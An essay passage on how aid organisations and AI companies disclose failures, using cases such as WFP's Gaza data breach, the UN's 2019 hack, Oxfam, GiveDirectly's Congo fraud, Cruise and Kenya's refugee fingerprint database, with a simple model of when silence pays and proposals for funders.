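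WFP has since said little in public about the breach. On 23 June its acting head told the Executive Board that the cyber-attack was "being managed as well as it can be" (Skau, *Opening remarks by the Acting Executive Director*, 2026). WFP had already informed the Board of the attack, which had partly prompted his recent trip to Jerusalem. None of the resolutions in *Decisions and recommendations of the 2026 annual session of the Executive Board* (WFP, 2026) concerns the breach. A month later WFP staff briefed the Board on how the agency answers to the people it serves. Their published slides, *Protection and Accountability to Affected People* (WFP, 2026), do not mention the breach, though staff may have discussed it in the meeting. WFP does not appear to have published an investigation, a risk assessment or a count of the people affected.

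### The UN's silence in 2019

In July 2019 hackers entered the networks of the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. UN technicians noticed about a month later. In a 30 August alert to technical teams, they wrote that they were working "under the assumption that the entire domain is compromised" and believed the attackers were dormant, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Leaked docs show dozens of United Nations servers hacked in apparent espionage*.

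The UN told other staff almost nothing about the hack. The president of the UN Staff Council told the Associated Press that they received an email on 26 September about "infrastructure maintenance work" (*Leaked report shows United Nations suffered hack*, Inquirer Technology, 2020). Adams reports in *Leaked Report Reveals United Nations Suffered Major Data Breach* that the UN told staff to reset their passwords without explaining why. They learned the reason in January 2020, when The New Humanitarian obtained a confidential internal report listing 42 compromised servers and 25 suspicious ones.

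The UN then confirmed that the attack had compromised staff records, health insurance data and commercial contracts, according to Insurance Business' *United Nations offices sustain massive cyberattack*. Three of the 42 servers belonged to the UN human rights office, which collects testimony against governments. Its spokesman, Rupert Colville, said that the hackers "did not get very far" and had compromised nothing confidential. Jake Williams, a former US government hacker who read the report for the Associated Press, said they had compromised the system that controls the office's user permissions. Colville may have been right, but the hackers had cleared the logs that would have recorded what they looked at, so a witness who had given the office evidence would have had only his statement to rely on.

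Aamir reports in *Report reveals hackers infiltrated UN servers in Geneva and Vienna last year* that the UN explained its silence by saying it had not been able to determine the nature and scope of the incident. This is a poor reason for telling nobody. If an organisation does not know whose data the intruders took, more people may need a warning, and the UN's technicians had already assumed that the entire domain was compromised. The logs were also gone, so the UN might never have learned the scope. The ICRC announced its own breach the day after confirming it, before it knew who the hackers were or how they had got in.

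A better argument for a short delay is that attackers still inside a network may respond to an announcement by hiding more carefully or destroying evidence before technicians can lock them out. This could have justified silence for some days or weeks while the UN rebuilt machines and changed passwords, but not for five months. A mass password reset would probably have alerted the attackers anyway.

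The silence also increased the remaining danger. Someone who thinks a password reset is routine maintenance has no reason to change the same password on her private email, or to distrust a message that mentions her health insurance. Peter Micek, a lawyer at Access Now, told the Associated Press that telling people what to look out for was best practice, and he called the decision to keep staff uninformed "terrible". The UN has legal immunity, so no court or regulator could make it explain itself.

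### The 72-hour rule

7amleh measured WFP's 17-day delay against a 72-hour standard for breach notification. The 72-hour figure comes from Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. An organisation that controls personal data must tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. European regulators take "aware" to mean reasonably certain that someone has compromised personal data. A late report must explain the delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

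Article 34 separately requires an organisation to tell individuals about a breach that is likely to create a high risk for them. It must do so in plain language and "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. The organisation need not tell people if the stolen data is unreadable, for example because of encryption, or if it has since removed the high risk. If contacting everyone individually would take disproportionate effort, it must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective. If an organisation wrongly decides not to tell people, the regulator can order it to.

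By their own account of their legal position, none of the three organisations was under these duties. Some of the national societies that had supplied data to the ICRC are based in the EU and must follow the GDPR, so they may have had to report the breach to their own regulators. The law is still a useful comparison. Counting from 18 January, the ICRC's 72 hours would have ended on 21 January, two days after its public announcement. If the press reports are right, WFP's would have ended on 18 or 19 May, about 12 days before it told families.

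Strictly, those families were owed a notice "without undue delay", so 7amleh's comparison mixes up the two duties. WFP's delay is hard to defend under either duty. Tracing 600,000 households individually would have taken months, but WFP sent one Telegram message, which should not have taken two weeks to write.

The GDPR also deals sensibly with uncertainty, which the UN gave as its reason for silence. An organisation can send the regulator what it knows within 72 hours and supply the rest in stages. The first report has to give the type of breach, roughly how many people and records it concerns, a contact point, the likely consequences and what the organisation is doing about them. If the organisation does not have a number yet, it can say so.

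### How soon, by what route and in how much detail

Researchers have not yet tested how aid organisations can best communicate about cyber incidents. In *Cybersecurity threats, challenges, and strategies in humanitarian operations*, Anfuso, Bartolucci and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of how these organisations prepare for and respond to such incidents. They kept 34 of 1,569 records and found "a complete absence of knowledge" about how organisations should communicate in such a crisis. They excluded blog posts and anything not in English, so they may have missed some practical experience. For now, organisations have to reason from a few cases and from what a warning is supposed to achieve.

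A warning helps only if it arrives while people can still act on it. A family in Gaza that knew about the theft could refuse to answer questions from a caller who claimed to work for WFP, even though it could not change its ID numbers. Scammers can start calling as soon as they have the phone numbers. Location data loses accuracy as families move, so it was probably most dangerous in the first days after the theft, before WFP had told anyone. Organisations therefore have reason to send a short warning as soon as they are reasonably sure of a breach, and to explain the causes later.

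The right channel depends on how people live. Telegram is fast and cheap, and people who registered through an app had access to a phone at the time. But some will have borrowed the phone or lost it since, and a scammer can copy the look of an official message. WFP gives food or cash to about 1.6 million people in Gaza each month, as Antoniuk notes, so it could also post the notice where people collect aid and have staff read it aloud. People could then check there whether a message on their phone was genuine.

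Affected people and the public need different details. A mother in Gaza needs to know whether the intruders know which neighbourhood her family lives in, and what she should do. She has little use for the name of the faulty software, but donors and other aid organisations need to know the cause because they may run the same software. The ICRC could safely name the flaw in its log-in module, which was already in a public catalogue, once it had taken the affected servers offline. An organisation that has not yet repaired a flaw should first tell other users of the software privately.

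Organisations often keep a notice vague because they fear alarming people, who might then stop registering for aid they need or reporting abuses to a human rights office. The ICRC's experience is somewhat reassuring, because most of the people it had informed wanted it to continue searching for their relatives. They may not be typical, since people who had lost trust in the ICRC could have been harder to reach, and few parents would abandon a search for a missing child. But people who stay away after an honest warning may have good reason to, and an organisation that hides the danger prevents them from making that decision.

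### When the notice itself is dangerous

A letter from the Red Cross, or a phone call if someone else is listening, can reveal that a person in the house has asked about a missing relative, perhaps one who joined an armed group. The ICRC therefore assessed the risk to each person before contacting them, even though this slowed the process.

In Gaza, by contrast, most of the population had registered for aid, so an armed group could not learn anything about a particular family from a public message about the app. The danger came from the stolen data, and the message added little to it. WFP therefore had much less reason than the ICRC to wait for individual assessments.

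When people need to keep their presence in a database secret, the safest first step is usually a general announcement that names nobody and a hotline they can call from wherever they feel safe. Staff must check who is calling before they confirm anything, or a persecutor can use the hotline to find out who is on the list. The organization can then contact those in most danger individually, through someone they already trust. The announcement should leave out nationalities and places if these would help whoever holds the data.

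Some people may be safer if nobody contacts them. An organisation could misuse this as an excuse for silence, which also protects its reputation and income. To reduce that temptation, it could have someone who does not run the failed system make the decision, record the reason and review it on a fixed date. The UN would have found it difficult to justify its silence from August to January if it had had to review its reason every two weeks.

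### People who do not know a model was used

People who read about a stolen registration database can remember whether they registered, but a woman refused cash on the basis of a model's score may not know that a model was used. In Jordan, even specialists could not tell whether Takaful's formula was AI. WFP plans to use more of these tools. In the speech where he mentioned the cyber-attack, Skau named greater use of AI in planning and decision-making as a priority for 2026.

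The GDPR's breach rules would not help a widow who wrongly gets a low score from a model that is running exactly as its developers built it. The rules cover breaches of security that lead to the loss, alteration or exposure of personal data. No such breach has occurred, so the 72-hour notification deadline does not apply. Any duty to tell her has to come from other laws or from the organisation's own rules.

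For AI decisions, notification has to begin before anything goes wrong. A message refusing someone aid should tell her that a computer program helped make the decision and how she can ask a person to review it. Showing her the main facts the program used would help even more. In Jordan, a message that gave Fatima's household size as one would have shown her at once why the fund had probably refused her.

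An agency that worries people will cheat if they know how its formula works can still show each family its own record, which reveals much less than publishing the weights. Sensitive parts of the record, such as a disability or a past assault, should not be sent by text message to a shared phone and are better shown in person.

An agency can explain a scoring system to people in a refugee camp. In April 2026 WFP began giving Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh different amounts of food aid according to need. Its staff explained the complex targeting model in simple messages in several languages, and trained refugee volunteers to explain them. In its slides for the Board, WFP reports that cases reaching its complaint channels fell from 29,000 in April to 12,000 in June, and it credits openness and work with community leaders. People may also have given up complaining, or had fewer questions once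 the change was familiar. WFP does not say in the slides whether the model used AI, but an agency would have to do the same work to explain one that did.

After an AI failure, an agency may not know which people were affected, which is usually less of a problem when a file is stolen. The invented agency knows from its random check that roughly 4,000 of its 20,000 refusals were wrong, but it can name only the 40 families its staff found. Telling only those 40 would leave almost all the other wrongly refused families believing they do not qualify, while telling all 20,000 would lead about four in five to hope for money they will not get.

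Telling all 20,000 families is still better, provided the message makes clear that the agency is checking its decisions and that many will stay the same. Families who have borrowed money or are thinking of taking a child out of school may decide differently if they know that a refusal is under review. The agency should be honest about how long this will take, since 20 teams each visiting five households a day would need 200 working days to see everyone. If the investigators trace most of the errors to one cause, such as an office that recorded children wrongly, the agency could start with the families registered there.

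Reaching chatbot users is harder still, since the agency may have no list of them. Suppose that for a week an aid chatbot gave out the wrong opening days for a clinic. The agency could display a correction when users next open the chat, and post it at the clinic too. If it keeps conversation records, it could write to those who asked about the clinic. It should not start collecting everyone's names and phone numbers just to send corrections, because this would create another database that someone could steal.

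### What a useful notice contains

The table gives possible wording for a breach like the one in Gaza and for the invented agency's wrong refusals. The details are illustrative.

| What people need to know | After a data breach | After wrong refusals by a model |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | "On 14 May someone broke into our registration app." | "From March to June a computer program helped us decide who gets cash. It made mistakes." |
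| Whether it concerns them | "If you registered before that date, assume they have your name, ID number, phone number and neighbourhood." | "If we refused you in those months, our decision may be wrong." |
| What could happen to them | "Someone may call and pretend to work for us, or use the data to find you." | "You may have missed payments you should have had." |
| What they can do now | "Do not give information or money to callers. Ask our staff at the food distribution point if you are unsure." | "You do not need to apply again. Tell us if you have moved." |
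| What the organisation is doing | "The app is closed. You can register with our staff instead." | "We are checking every refusal, and a person will make each new decision." |
| What it does not know yet | "We do not know who did this. We will write again on Sunday." | "We do not know how many families are affected. We will write again by 1 August." |
| Where to ask or complain | "Calls to this number are free. Calling will not affect your aid." | "Calls to this number are free. Complaining will not affect your new decision." |

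Promising a follow-up message on a fixed date makes it easier to send the first one early, because the organisation doesn't have to wait until every fact is certain. It also gives people a date to hold the organisation to. The promise that calling will not affect someone's aid has to be true, and staff need to know about it before people start to call.

An organisation should test the notice on a few people from the community before sending it, which takes an afternoon. It should also read the notice aloud, since some of those who most need it can't read. Afterwards, where calling is safe, it could phone 200 people chosen at random from the list and ask whether they had heard about the incident and what they thought they should do. The ICRC and WFP have described how they sent their messages, but neither appears to have published how many people received and understood them.

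## What admitting a mistake costs and how funders can change it

Anyone who receives a notice warning families about a stolen register can forward it, so it will reach donors within hours. Managers deciding whether to send it therefore also have to consider next year's income. A simple model with illustrative figures shows when that concern favours staying silent.

### When silence pays

Let D be the funding an organisation loses by disclosing a failure itself. If it stays silent and somebody else exposes the failure, it loses D plus an extra amount, C, because donors are now angry about the concealment too. Let p be the chance of exposure. Disclosure costs D, and silence costs p(D + C) on average, so on money alone silence pays when

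$$p < \frac{D}{D + C}$$

If D is $2 million and C is $3 million, the threshold is 40%. A manager who sees a 10% chance of exposure would expect silence to cost $500,000, a quarter of the $2 million cost of admitting the mistake.

The chance of exposure depends heavily on whether the people harmed can get anyone outside the organisation to listen. Suppose a failure deprives 1,900 families of their payments, and each family has a one in 1,000 chance of getting its story to a donor, regulator or journalist. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 85%, so the organisation does better to disclose. If each family's chance is one in 10,000, the chance of exposure drops to about 17%, and the organisation does better to stay silent. These figures assume that the families' chances are independent. If one dishonest call centre can block every complaint, exposure is even less likely. The two conditions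 that make learning hard in aid therefore reinforce each other, because fear of losing money gives an organisation a reason to hide a failure and the weak position of affected people makes hiding it safer.

The model leaves out a good deal. It doesn't include the families' losses or an organisation's duty to warn people in danger, whatever the consequences for itself. A hidden fault also tends to go on doing harm, and the chance that it will have been exposed grows over time. At 10% a year, that chance reaches 41% within five years, just above the threshold, though the manager who chose silence may have changed jobs by then. Staff who know about a cover-up may keep the next problem to themselves or take it to a journalist.

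### Oxfam after 2018

The Oxfam scandal concerned sexual misconduct, not technology, but the charity's accounts give some idea of what exposure can cost. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, Oxfam GB investigated its staff there. It dismissed four people, and three resigned. In August 2011 it told the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that it was looking into inappropriate sexual behaviour, bullying, harassment and intimidation of staff. It did not tell the regulator about possible sexual crimes involving minors.

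The Times broke the story in February 2018, and the regulator, the Charity Commission, opened an inquiry. In June 2019 it concluded that Oxfam's reports to donors and to the Commission itself had not been "as full and frank" as they should have been. It thought that Oxfam's wish to protect its reputation and donor relationships had at times influenced what it disclosed. The Herald reported that Oxfam had also failed to properly investigate allegations that some victims were as young as 12 or 13. The Commission found mismanagement, issued an official warning and ordered the trustees to submit a plan for putting things right.

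Oxfam lost 7,000 regular givers in the immediate aftermath. Regular giving fell from £52.2 million to £47 million in the following financial year, according to Civil Society, a British news site about charities. The UK government did not formally suspend Oxfam's funding at that point. DFID, the aid ministry at the time, said in its *Response to Charity Commission report on Oxfam* that Oxfam had agreed to stop bidding for new government money until the ministry was satisfied with its standards. That took about three years. Civil Society (2019) reported that many other institutional donors froze existing or new funding.

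Oxfam's total income nevertheless rose slightly, from £427.2 million to £434.1 million, because legacies jumped from £18 million to £54.4 million. Without legacies, income fell by about £29 million, or 7%. Civil Society reported a smaller jump in legacies, which would make the fall about 3%, but Oxfam's figure fits the next year's accounts better. Some of that fall had other causes, including fewer emergency appeals and a poor year for shops. Total income then dropped to £367 million in 2019/20, mostly because the exceptional legacies ended. But Civil Society's *Oxfam sees income fall by £67m* (2020) also lists a £17.4 million fall in institutional funding, which Oxfam blamed partly on Brexit and partly on its withdrawal from government bids.

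Most of this cost fell on Oxfam's staff and the families it helped, rather than on the people who had hidden the abuse. Oxfam cut £16 million of aid projects, according to Church Times, and its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) acknowledges that the charity did not renew staff contracts in some countries.

The accounts don't show D and C separately, because donors learned of the abuse and the concealment at the same time. Some would have left in 2011 if Oxfam had told them everything. One could even argue that Oxfam benefited financially from its silence, since it kept those donors for almost seven years.

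### GiveDirectly's fraud in Congo

GiveDirectly, a US charity that makes payments by mobile phone, published an account of its own failure. In South Kivu, in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo, it had set aside about $7 million for 5,000 households. Each was to receive $392 and then $40 a month for two years. Recipients normally register their own SIM cards with independent agents, but in this program GiveDirectly let its staff do it, to spare recipients a journey it considered dangerous. Some staff registered a card in a recipient's name, kept it, and put a different card in her phone. From late August 2022 they collected the money sent to the cards they had kept.

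GiveDirectly had separate teams to audit payments and call recipients afterwards, but the thieves had recruited people in all of them and suppressed complaints from families who had received nothing. The thieves had also chosen the places where p was lowest. They picked the most remote villages because residents were unlikely to complain, GiveDirectly said in *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023), a post on its website.

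Newly hired internal auditors discovered the scheme in January 2023. They noticed signs of fraud in nearby Ituri, which was a near miss because payments there had not yet begun. GiveDirectly then saw similar signs in South Kivu and stopped payments. With help from the local prosecutor's office, it obtained phone-company records that showed where the money had gone.

GiveDirectly published its account of the theft on 5 June 2023, after giving the story to three news outlets, according to The NonProfit Times' *Officials Hope Transparency On Theft Will Blunt Criticism*. It described how the theft worked, called the SIM card exception its own error, and apologised to recipients before donors. It first estimated that $900,000 had been taken from more than 1,700 families. In November it raised the estimate to just under $1.2 million and 1,900 families, and said it had recovered $11,500. GiveDirectly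 presented the loss as 0.8% of the money it had delivered worldwide in 2022. The loss was also about 17% of the programme's budget, which would have mattered more to that programme's funders.

GiveDirectly said that no threat or outside requirement had prompted the post, but it probably could not have kept the theft secret for long. American non-profits must report significant thefts, including any over $250,000, on Form 990, their public tax return. *Call Me Maybe?* (2026), a study of how donors react to such disclosures, notes that these returns appear after a delay. Prosecutors, a phone company and many former employees also knew about the theft. Because it was almost certain to become public, publishing early was probably the less damaging choice as well as the right one, and it let GiveDirectly give its own explanation first.

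GiveDirectly's audited accounts show no obvious penalty for the disclosure. Gifts from individuals rose from $53.2 million in 2022 to $73.9 million in 2023, the year of the disclosure, according to *Financial Statements For the Years Ended December 31, 2023 and 2022* (2024). All private giving rose from $95.6 million to $112.3 million, and then to $181.9 million in 2024, according to *Financial Statements For the Years Ended December 31, 2024 and 2023* (2025).

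Government and multilateral grants fell from $72.4 million to $13.2 million in 2023, more likely because large pandemic programmes ended than because funders were punishing GiveDirectly. Its spending on Covid and poverty relief in the United States fell from $83.6 million to $3.3 million in the same year. A few big donors can also move these totals, since two provided 42% of revenue in 2022. Nobody can know what GiveDirectly would have raised without the theft, but private donors clearly kept giving.

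GiveDirectly served the families who had lost the money less well. Reporters from The New Humanitarian interviewed 12 victims in late 2023 for an article that The African Mirror republished as *GiveDirectly cash aid fraud led to broken families and mounting debts*. One mother of six had given up her job and borrowed money to start a business, expecting payments that never came. She lost the title to her family's land, and her husband left. She had contacted GiveDirectly's office several times when the payments should have been arriving. In September, three months after donors had read a full explanation, she said that staff were "only calling on us to be patient". GiveDirectly promised to send the missing transfers but not to compensate anyone for debts. Speaking out did little to change how the charity treated her, whereas donors could have taken their money elsewhere.

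### How donors react in experiments

The cases of Oxfam and GiveDirectly differ in too many ways to show how much candour helps an organisation. Oxfam had concealed sexual misconduct, while GiveDirectly had been robbed. An experiment can keep the misconduct the same and change only who reveals it.

Willems and Faulk (2019), in *Does voluntary disclosure matter when nonprofit organizations violate stakeholder trust?*, ran three such experiments with American adults. Participants imagined that they had given $100 to a fictitious charity, EarthLove, the year before. They read about the charity and said how much they would give this year. Some read about a minor fraud, in which one employee used the charity's resources for personal benefit, and others about a serious one involving three board members. The researchers also varied what participants learned about how the fraud became public. The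 third and largest experiment had 2,371 participants, with these average intended gifts:

| What participants read | Minor fraud | Serious fraud |
|---|---|---|
| No fraud | $101.50 | $101.50 |
| Fraud, with no word on who revealed it | $74.28 | $58.88 |
| The charity revealed it | $77.98 | $64.21 |
| A newspaper revealed it | $75.72 | $54.82 |
| Both revealed it | $73.35 | $55.42 |

Fraud reduced the intended gift by 23% to 46%, but who revealed it made little difference. In the model's terms, a charity lost $37.29 per donor (D) when it disclosed a serious fraud itself and $46.68 (D + C) when a newspaper exposed it. The threshold is therefore about 80%, twice that in the invented example. If the press also covers the charity's announcement, as it often would, the charity loses $46.08 and the threshold is 99%. The differences between the fraud groups were not statistically significant overall,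 so the true value of C could be zero. In that case, a charity would lose less by staying silent unless exposure was certain.

These results are discouraging, but everyone in the fraud groups read about the fraud. In real life, most donors never see a charity's blog post, while many see a front-page scandal. If an announcement reached only a fifth of donors and an exposure reached all of them, the expected loss from disclosing would fall to about $9 per donor, and the threshold to 20%. This helps explain why a charity might disclose, but also why it might do so as quietly as possible. Participants were also giving imaginary money, and they answered straight away, whereas a charity's candour might win some donors back over time.

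*Spreading the News*, by Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, used tax returns to study real donations to American non-profits after a theft, comparing them with what each charity wrote about the theft on its Form 990. Donations fell, and fell further when the news covered the theft. Among charities that received coverage, those that had not explained the theft openly lost more. Without coverage, openness made no detectable difference. Donors were also more forgiving when a charity had recovered more of the money and improved its controls. Openness therefore seems to reduce the loss of donations when the press reports a theft. However, well-run charities may be both more open and better at keeping donors, and a study of tax returns cannot fully separate the effect of openness from that of good management.

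The wording of an admission may matter more than its source. Willems and Faulk described the fraud in the same words every time. They contrast their results with an earlier study of public bodies, in which a newspaper article reduced people's trust but the organisation's own press release, which could explain what the organisation was doing about the problem, did not. Donors also differ in how they decide after bad news. *Do accounting disclosures help or hinder individual donors' trust repair* (2022), based on interviews with 32 Australian donors, distinguishes three types, so an average gift may obscure very different reactions.

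### Voluntary failure reports

If every charity regularly published its failures, a single admission would attract less attention. Engineers Without Borders Canada, a development charity, tried to set an example by publishing an annual failure report from 2008. Staff wrote short signed accounts of their own mistakes, such as pilots that never spread or equipment that nobody had arranged to maintain. In 2011 the charity launched Admitting Failure, a website where any aid organisation could post similar stories. The mobile-technology network MobileActive had started FailFaire in 2010, a series of evening events where people gave brief, often funny talks about technology projects that had failed. The World Bank hosted one in Washington the same year.

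None of these became a normal part of aid work. The failure reports lasted about a decade, the website never attracted the steady flow of stories its founders hoped for, and the events depended on a few enthusiasts. A possible reason, going by the model, is that an organisation that posted a failure risked its own funding, while the benefit went to readers at other organisations. No large funder required these reports or rewarded them.

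The same incentive affected what people admitted. Contributors mostly chose failures that were fairly safe to disclose because they were small or long past. They usually described affected people as users who had not taken to a new tool, and rarely as people a project had hurt. An evening of amusing talks is also a poor place to discuss a family that lost its food ration. The reports probably helped staff to talk more openly about bad planning, but they contained few incidents in the sense used here.

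GiveDirectly's *risks we faced delivering cash in 2024* (2025) is a newer kind of report that comes closer to what is needed. It gives counts of fraud, abuse and safety incidents for the year. Known fraud took 0.19% of the $126 million the charity delivered. Investigators substantiated five of the eight most serious abuse cases involving its staff. GiveDirectly publishes the number of such cases but not the details, to protect the people abused. It also lists as a problem that it received too few reports from some remote programmes, where people may have had no safe way to complain. After South Kivu, that is a sensible worry. A charity that publishes only its totals would be tempted to present the low number of reports as good news.

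### What funders can change

A funder can influence all three quantities in the model. It can reduce what an organisation loses by reporting a mistake, increase what it loses by hiding one, and make exposure more likely. The table starts from the invented figures above.

| Funder's policy | Loss if the organisation discloses | Loss if others expose it | Silence pays when the chance of exposure is below |
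|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |
| Reporting does not by itself end a grant | $0.5 million | $5 million | 10% |
| Heavier penalty for concealment | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| Both | $0.5 million | $10 million | 5% |

No-fault reporting, under which a report does not by itself bring punishment, has worked for decades in American aviation. A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA will usually escape a fine or the suspension of her licence, unless the violation was deliberate or criminal, or involved an accident. A grant agreement could work similarly. The funder would promise not to cut a grant because of an incident that the organisation reports within, say, a week of discovering it. The promise would not apply if managers had concealed the incident or punished whoever reported it, and it would not protect anyone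 who had abused people or stolen from them.

Organisations that receive US federal grants already have to promptly disclose credible evidence of fraud or bribery connected with the money, and the government can suspend or end an award if they don't. But an unencrypted register or a scoring model that excludes widows is usually not a crime, so this duty does not cover it. Funders could extend the duty to any incident that harmed affected people or exposed them to harm.

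The Oxfam case shows why funders need to be careful how they punish charities. Ending a food programme because managers hid something punishes the families who eat the food. A funder would do better to keep current programmes running under outside supervision, or move them to another organisation, while barring the charity from new grants and insisting that the managers responsible leave.

Penalties also become useless when voice is very weak. If the chance of exposure is 1%, a charity that would lose $500,000 by disclosing has no financial reason to do so unless exposure would cost it more than $50 million, which no funder could sensibly threaten. It is more practical for funders to raise the chance of exposure by paying for random checks of refused households and for complaint channels that the charity does not control. With the original penalties of $2 million and $5 million, a check with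 a 60% chance of finding a fault would make disclosure the cheaper choice.

Disclosure leads to bills as well as lost donations. GiveDirectly said it would have to find more money to pay the defrauded families. According to its accounts, government auditors can also ask for grant money back if they disallow an expense. An organisation that reports a theft may therefore have to pay for the investigation, repay the donor and pay the recipients a second time. Funders could put 1% of every grant into a shared reserve for investigation and repair. One percent of the $144 million GiveDirectly delivered in 2022 would have been $1.44 million, slightly more than the thieves took. The organisation should still pay part of each loss, perhaps a fifth, so that it has a reason to prevent the next one.

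Funders need to agree in advance that a charity can use their money to compensate people harmed by its mistakes. Washington State University's *You did what with my donation?* (2019) describes research showing that donors feel betrayed when a charity spends an earmarked gift on something else, even another good cause, and become less willing to give again. A charity that rightly diverted money from a school project to compensate victims of a data breach could lose donors.

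Funders also have to be careful with numbers, because comparing charities by how many problems they report would favour those that had not looked for any. Oxfam received 155 safeguarding reports in 2017/18, after appealing for survivors to come forward, and 80 the following year. It warned in its 2019 annual report that better recording would probably raise the corruption losses it reports in future.

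### Whether leniency protects wrongdoers

One objection to no-fault reporting is that it lets people escape accountability. Charities have a long history of dealing with abuse quietly, and a promise of leniency could help a manager record a serious offence as a mere incident. Leniency might also weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Yet the main practical conclusion of Willems and Faulk's experiments was that a charity does better to avoid a crisis than to repair one.

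Funders should protect only the act of reporting. GiveDirectly's donors could keep supporting it while it dismissed staff and referred suspects to prosecutors. Similarly, a funder can keep paying a charity that reports an abuser and still require it to dismiss him and tell the police, where this is safe for the victim. Affected people should keep every right they have to complain or claim compensation, because a funder has no right to waive their claims. The organisation still pays part of the cost of repair, so it has a financial reason to be careful.

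A manager who ignored warnings for a year and then reported the resulting breach within a day would meet the deadline, though she bears much of the blame. The funder could deny protection to organisations that ignored a written warning, but that might discourage people from writing warnings down. A reasonable compromise is to keep the grant and replace the manager. Somebody outside both the charity and the funder's grants team should make these decisions, since grant officers may also prefer not to learn that a programme they chose has failed.

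### What disclosure costs AI companies

AI companies make a similar calculation, but lawsuits, sales and regulation matter more to them. A refugee can rarely sue the agency that holds her data, so disclosing a mistake exposes an aid organisation to few legal claims. (Even so, the UN, which has legal immunity, kept quiet about its 2019 hack.) For an AI company, legal claims may be the largest cost of disclosure, because a lawyer for someone the system has harmed can quote the company's own account of what went wrong. American federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to fix things, but many courts admit the company's internal report on the cause. Lawsuits also make a hidden mistake more likely to come out, because plaintiffs can demand internal messages.

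The effect on sales is harder to predict. An AI company often has thousands of customers, few of them important enough to influence it by promising leniency or threatening a penalty, as a major donor can. Its competitors may have the same fault and say nothing, so the first company to admit it can look like the worst, much as WFP did when it published its audit. But Willems and Faulk cite an earlier experiment in which consumers were more willing to buy from a company that disclosed bad news itself. They could not reproduce this effect with charity donors. Admitting a mistake may therefore do less harm to a business than to a charity, though an organisation choosing an AI supplier may not react as those consumers did.

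Public incident databases give a company nothing to make up for what it loses by admitting a mistake. In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) examined two of the main databases, including the AI Incident Database, and found that both relied on voluntary reporting and offered no incentive to report. They recommend laws for particular sectors that require or encourage reporting.

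Regulators can punish concealment severely when a company needs their permission to operate. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator left out the dragging. California officials said Cruise had not shown them video of the dragging either, which Cruise disputed. Three weeks after the accident, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise later paid $2 million in federal penalties for its incomplete reports, but losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country and laid off about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding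 the taxi business, citing cost and competition.

Cruise could hardly have expected to keep the accident quiet. It happened on a city street, the car had filmed it, and police and doctors dealt with the victim. An AI company whose scoring model wrongly refuses cash to refugees is much less likely to be exposed, and the refugees probably don't know its name. Some recent laws punish companies for failing to report serious AI incidents, but a penalty does little to deter a company if nobody outside it is likely to find out. The aid agency that buys the model can best change this. It could check refusals at random and agree to keep the contract if the developer reports a fault promptly. If the agency's checks revealed a fault the developer had knowingly hidden, the developer would lose the contract and pay for the repair.

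## Repairing the harm and checking that the lesson was applied

An organisation that has admitted a fault still has to fix the system, repair the harm to each person, and change the practice that caused the fault. Suppose a clerk records a widow's household details incorrectly, and a scoring model then denies her cash aid. Correcting her record takes a minute and fixes the system, but it doesn't give her the three months of payments she missed or stop the clerk's office from making the same mistake with other families.

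Organisations are tempted to stop after repairing the system, because their own technicians can do it and everyone can see when it is finished. The ICRC could secure its servers without finding any of the people whose details the hackers had copied. Repairing the harm means tracing people, establishing what they lost and often paying them. Changing the practice may mean admitting that a rule was wrong from the start. If complaint software closes a case when a clerk corrects the record, managers can truthfully report every case closed while a widow is still waiting for her money.

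### Kenyans in the refugee database

Kenya opened the Dadaab camps near the Somali border in 1991 and 1992 for people fleeing Somalia's civil war. Kenyan citizens of Somali ethnicity lived nearby, and drought repeatedly killed their livestock. The camps had food, clinics and schools, so thousands of Kenyans registered themselves or their children as refugees. Human Rights Watch (2025) interviewed 16 people whose relatives or family friends had taken them to a camp. Two were under three years old at the time, and four stayed only a few days or hours. Some adults had other motives. *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026) describes a man who registered hoping to join his wife abroad.

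UNHCR registered refugees on the government's behalf and began taking fingerprints in 2007, partly to stop fraud in food distribution. In April 2016, as the government took over registration, UNHCR gave the government's refugee department access to the database. According to Human Rights Watch, UNHCR took no additional steps at the handover to tell the people in the database about this access.

Every Kenyan must apply for a national identity card at 18. Officials check each applicant's details and fingerprints against the list of registered refugees and refuse anyone on it. Amina Saida, whose parents took her to Dadaab when she was two, applied in 2022. She told Okata that the registrar refused her because she was "from Somalia", although she had shown her parents' Kenyan identity cards.

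The fingerprint match was correct in such cases, because the applicant and the child in the camp were the same person. The mistake was treating a refugee record as proof of foreign nationality. An audit of the matching software would have found nothing wrong, and more accurate software might have blocked more Kenyans.

UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had referred everyone it registered to Kenya's National Registration Bureau, which took its own fingerprints and could therefore identify Kenyans. But the bureau registers citizens only once they turn 18, so it would normally have had no earlier record of a child.

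It is also unclear which copy of the fingerprints blocks people's applications. *Project Profile* (2026), an investigation of biometrics in aid by the Kenyan outlet The Elephant, quotes an unnamed government source who said officials may check UNHCR's records when someone applies for a card. Neither the government nor UNHCR has confirmed this, and UNHCR told The Elephant that nobody had cross-matched the two sets of fingerprints when registering asylum seekers. The bureau may be using prints it took itself. If so, deleting a person from UNHCR's database would not be enough to get her a card.

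A Kenyan without a national ID card cannot open a bank account, buy a SIM card or legally hold a job. One man completed a college course but could not formally graduate, because he needed a national ID to rent the gown. In May 2021 two people set out for Nairobi to discuss the problem with members of parliament. Police stopped them at a checkpoint and held them overnight because they had no identity cards.

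### Vetting and the court case

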